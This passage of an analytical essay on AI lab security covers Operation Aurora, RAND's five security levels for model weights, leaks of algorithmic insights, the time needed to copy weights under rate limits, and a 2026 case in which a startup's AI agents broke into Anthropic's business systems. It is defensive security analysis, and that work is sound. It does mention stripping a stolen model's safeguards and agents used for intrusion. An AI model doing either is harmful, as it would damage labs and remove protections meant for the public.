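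Google already had the main protections of BeyondCorp when Ding began copying files. The indictment describes checks on every device, two-factor login for all employees, and limits on who could see the documents he took. Prosecutors had to show that Google made reasonable efforts to protect its secrets, so they had reason to describe these measures favourably. But even if the measures all worked perfectly, they would not have stopped Ding, who used his own login and a Google-issued laptop to open files his job allowed him to read. BeyondCorp can block access to a file, but it has little control over what an authorised person does with the contents.

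To stop someone like Ding, a company has to limit how much each employee can read, restrict uploads to outside accounts, and investigate unusual copying early. Google did some of this, and investigators could use its records to trace the old uploads once they had a reason to look. The same measures would help against an outsider who took over an engineer's laptop, because that attacker would also be using a genuine login on an approved device.

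## How do writers on AI security use the case, and does the comparison hold?

Two of the best-known arguments that AI labs need much better security came out in 2024. Both cite the attack on Google as evidence, but only in a few words.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), examines how attackers might steal model weights and what it would take to stop them. It mentions Operation Aurora in one sentence of an appendix on real attacks, as an example of attackers who pick a target first and then look for a flaw in something the target uses. RAND describes it as a targeted phishing campaign that "compromised trade secrets of leading U.S. companies".

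Aurora fits poorly in the category where RAND places it. RAND contrasts attackers in that category with groups that collect flaws in widely used software and exploit them in one operation after another. The Aurora attackers are closer to those groups, because they used a flaw in Internet Explorer, a widely used browser, against many companies.

RAND also lists Google among organisations that "invested heavily in security" and still suffered severe breaches, alongside US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme. It cites a March 2010 Wired article by Kim Zetter, "'Google' Hackers Had Ability to Alter Source Code".

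Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, seems to go further than that headline in Situational Awareness, a series of essays from June 2024. His security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, lists "Modify Google source code" among the things that "nation-states (or less advanced actors)" have been able to do. The chapter does not name Aurora but links to Wikipedia's article on it, probably to support this item, though the link would also suit another item about phishing at major tech companies.

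There is no public evidence that the attackers modified any of Google's code. They may have had enough access to do so, and Aschenbrenner's "able to" could mean only that. But attackers actually carried out most of the other feats on his list, so readers will naturally assume that someone modified Google's code too. Several of those feats also appear in the appendix to RAND's report, which Aschenbrenner recommends as the best public source on the subject. The claim may have come from Zetter's headline, with the word "ability" dropped.

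Both arguments would survive without Aurora, because they rest on many other attacks and on what experts think states can do.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and compiled 38 ways to steal a model's weights. These range from phishing and zero-days to bribery and armed break-ins, and the vast majority have real examples that the researchers found. The experts then rated how feasible each method is for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. They judged eight methods likely to be infeasible for criminals but feasible for leading states. A lab that can keep out criminals may therefore still be vulnerable to a government.

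RAND defined a security level to match each class of attacker:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Two-factor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | Software that lets staff use the weights with less risk of copying, two independent layers of defence |
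| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight layers |

Each level requires everything in the levels below it. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible". Some of the necessary technology did not exist yet, and labs would probably need help from the national security community.

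The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL4 and SL5 are therefore closer to informed guesses than to tested standards.

RAND includes zero trust, the principle behind BeyondCorp, in its requirements for SL1 through SL4, and makes it stricter at each level. By this standard, every lab should have some version of what Google built after Aurora, but would need much more to protect its weights from a state.

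RAND does not rate the Aurora attackers on its scale. They targeted dozens of companies with similar methods, which looks more like a standard operation than a top-priority one. If so, Aurora understates the danger to AI labs, because a state that badly wanted one lab's model could put far more effort into stealing it.

### Source code is more like know-how than weights

The Aurora attackers stole source code. The closest equivalent at an AI lab is its algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how used to build a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to cover them. These insights exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and many staff need them for their work. Google had much the same problem with its repository, because thousands of engineers needed access to it.

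Insights can be very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, two years of secret progress would be equivalent to having about eight times as much computing power. Aschenbrenner similarly estimates that stealing American labs' secrets would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster at least ten times larger.

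But a thief may not need to break into anything to get these insights, and we can learn little from Aurora about losses of that kind. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to acquire insights, and the experts they consulted rated methods that work through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs. An engineer can give away an important idea in a casual conversation, or take it to a new employer. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, emailed job offers to nearly everyone named on Google's paper about its Gemini model.

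Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly propose dividing up information so that few people know all of it. At the highest levels, a lab might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication. They expect this to disrupt daily work more than protecting weights would.

Weights are easier to protect, at least in principle, because hardly anyone needs to read them. Most staff and customers only need to send the model questions and get answers, which a lab can allow without letting them copy the weights. It can also keep the weights on a few guarded machines.

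A lab may have more copies of its model weights than it realises. RAND warns about backups and files left over from training. Aschenbrenner worries about the machines that run models for users, which he expects to be more numerous and much less well protected than those used for training.

Some employees may also need full access. In the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who worked on both RAND reports, shows how quickly this risk grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose 50 people can read the weights, and the lab is 98% sure that each one won't leak them. If their choices are independent, the chance that nobody leaks the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is nearly two in three. Some of RAND's experts wanted labs to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while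 others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic.

### How long it takes to copy a model

Weights also take longer to steal because the files are large. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 100 megabits a second, a thief would need about 44 hours to copy it. If the lab limited outgoing data to 1 megabit a second, the same theft would take about 185 days.

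| What the thief copies | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small body of training code (an invented example) | 10 megabytes | Under 1 second | 80 seconds |
| Everything on the Google code server described earlier | 600 gigabytes | 13 hours | 56 days |
| A model with a trillion weights | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 185 days |

The model is only about three times as large as everything on Google's server. But a code thief can take just the useful part, as the Aurora attackers reportedly did with Google's password system in less than two days. RAND leaves open whether part of a model would be useful to a thief. A model thief could also shrink the file first by rounding each weight to half a byte, which would cut the copying time by three quarters but probably reduce the model's quality.

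RAND includes a hardware limit on outgoing data in SL4, but its experts argued heatedly about it. Some thought it would be extremely useful and cost little, while others thought it would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

A limit like this only slows the theft, so the lab still has to notice it before the transfer finishes. Even a transfer that took six months could easily succeed at a lab that monitors its network badly. Google took 19 months to discover Linwei Ding's first uploads, and Nevo says the Russian hackers behind the SolarWinds attack, who hid a back door in a company's software updates, had about 14 months of undetected access to their victims.

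### What a thief would gain

A thief usually has to understand source code to get much out of it, but can run a model's weights without understanding them. Running them requires suitable chips, some expertise and the model's architecture (its basic structure), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

Nevo called these requirements "fairly small potatoes" compared with training a model. He cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting all the staff and infrastructure. The thief could also train away the model's safeguards and use it without being monitored. Nevo thought a stolen model might give a country "years of advantage" over where it would otherwise have been.

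That looks too high for a model that is already on sale. By late 2026 the best downloadable models were only months behind the best closed ones, so someone who stole a closed model would be only months ahead of someone who downloaded a free one. A stolen model also goes out of date as the lab releases better ones.

A developer can also catch up more cheaply through distillation, which means sending a model many questions and training another model on the answers. RAND counts this among its 38 methods, and it requires no break-in. The copy may be worse than the original, and the lab can limit how many questions each customer asks. But Google's attackers had no such option, because nobody could rebuild its login system by repeatedly logging in to Gmail.

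Stealing a model makes more sense if the lab has not released it, because outsiders cannot download or query it. Nevo's main concern was also misuse, where a few months could matter a lot. He argued that if a model can help someone do something terrible, it hardly matters that the company soon has a better one. This is a good reason to protect the most dangerous models, but protection will achieve less if another developer soon gives away a model with the same abilities.

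Aschenbrenner most fears a theft just before AI takes over the work of AI researchers, because he expects AI to improve very quickly after that. If China stole a model capable of this work, it could start the same process itself, even from well behind. In his view, a lead of a few months could then decide which country is militarily dominant, and both sides would have to rush past safety precautions. In 2024 he thought that stealing GPT-4 would hardly matter. His argument therefore depends on what AI will be able to do, and Aurora is not evidence about that. China would also need a huge number of chips to run enough copies of a stolen model, so the weights alone might not be enough.

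### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner expected secrets to leak long before weights did. In June 2024 he predicted that American labs would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets and staff talked about their work at parties. He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed China was already downloading the labs' research every night.

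The 24 months in Aschenbrenner's forecast ended in June 2026, and it is hard to tell from outside whether he was right. Ding's case does not settle it, because he copied the files before the forecast and they mostly concerned chips and data centres. A successful theft might never become public. Most of Aurora's victims never came forward, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had stayed secret.

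The small gap between Chinese and American labs is ambiguous evidence of whether American secrets leaked. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. By late 2026 the best downloadable models were Chinese and only months behind the American labs, which is roughly what he would have predicted if the secrets had leaked. But Chinese labs could also have caught up through their own research, hiring or distillation, and Aschenbrenner may have overestimated how much of the lead depended on secrecy.

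Aschenbrenner had better support for his claim that the labs' security was weak at the time, because one of them had admitted it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had published a framework with security levels from 0 to 4. According to Aschenbrenner, it acknowledged being at level 0, while a lab would need level 3 to keep out North Korea and level 4 to have any chance against priority operations by the most capable states. He thought Google DeepMind might well have the best security of any AI lab, because it could rely on Google's infrastructure. If he read the framework correctly, more than a decade of work on Google's network after Aurora had done little to protect model weights in particular.

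### The intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026 it emerged that Cathedral, an American startup, had used AI agents to get into the internal systems of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Cathedral's founders had worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, a now-defunct US government body. According to *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation* (Constantin, 2026), the startup builds cyberattack and cyberdefence tools for the US military. It therefore had a commercial interest in a dramatic result.

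The Washington Post saw a draft of Cathedral's report, and other outlets relayed the story. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in through flaws in business software made by other companies. It says they reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems, and said Cathedral had earlier spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

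Anthropic said the intruders had not reached its source code, its weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and had cut off access the same day. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), describes the two companies' disagreement about how much the intrusion matters. Cathedral called its findings a wake-up call for American companies and said it had looked at as little data as possible. Anthropic accused it of exaggerating the implications for national security and of not fully following the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, under which outsiders may look for flaws and report them.

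The Post asked Alex Stamos, who had investigated Aurora for several of its victims, to review Cathedral's report. Stamos is now head of security at Cognition, an AI coding company. He thought Cathedral had found a serious problem. He said that every company struggles with the risks of connecting outside software to its systems, but that Anthropic could have managed them better.

The intrusion resembles Aurora in one important way, which is that the intruders got around the company's strongest defences. The Aurora attackers often got in through overseas offices. Cathedral's agents failed with Anthropic's own software, then got in through its suppliers' software.

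RAND's ratings of what each class of attacker could do date from 2024, and RAND warned that some methods might become much easier. If a startup's agents can get into a leading lab's business systems in half a day, those ratings may already be too low for attackers less capable than states.

But the intrusion is weak evidence about how safe Anthropic's weights are. Cathedral says it held back, so it may not have tested how much further it could get, and a major state could try much harder. The intrusion is better evidence about how safe algorithmic insights are. According to 凤凰网, some of the Slack messages discussed advanced AI models, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list staff communications as one place where such insights are found. Anthropic's assurances covered its code and weights, which leaves open whether those messages revealed anything about how it builds its models.
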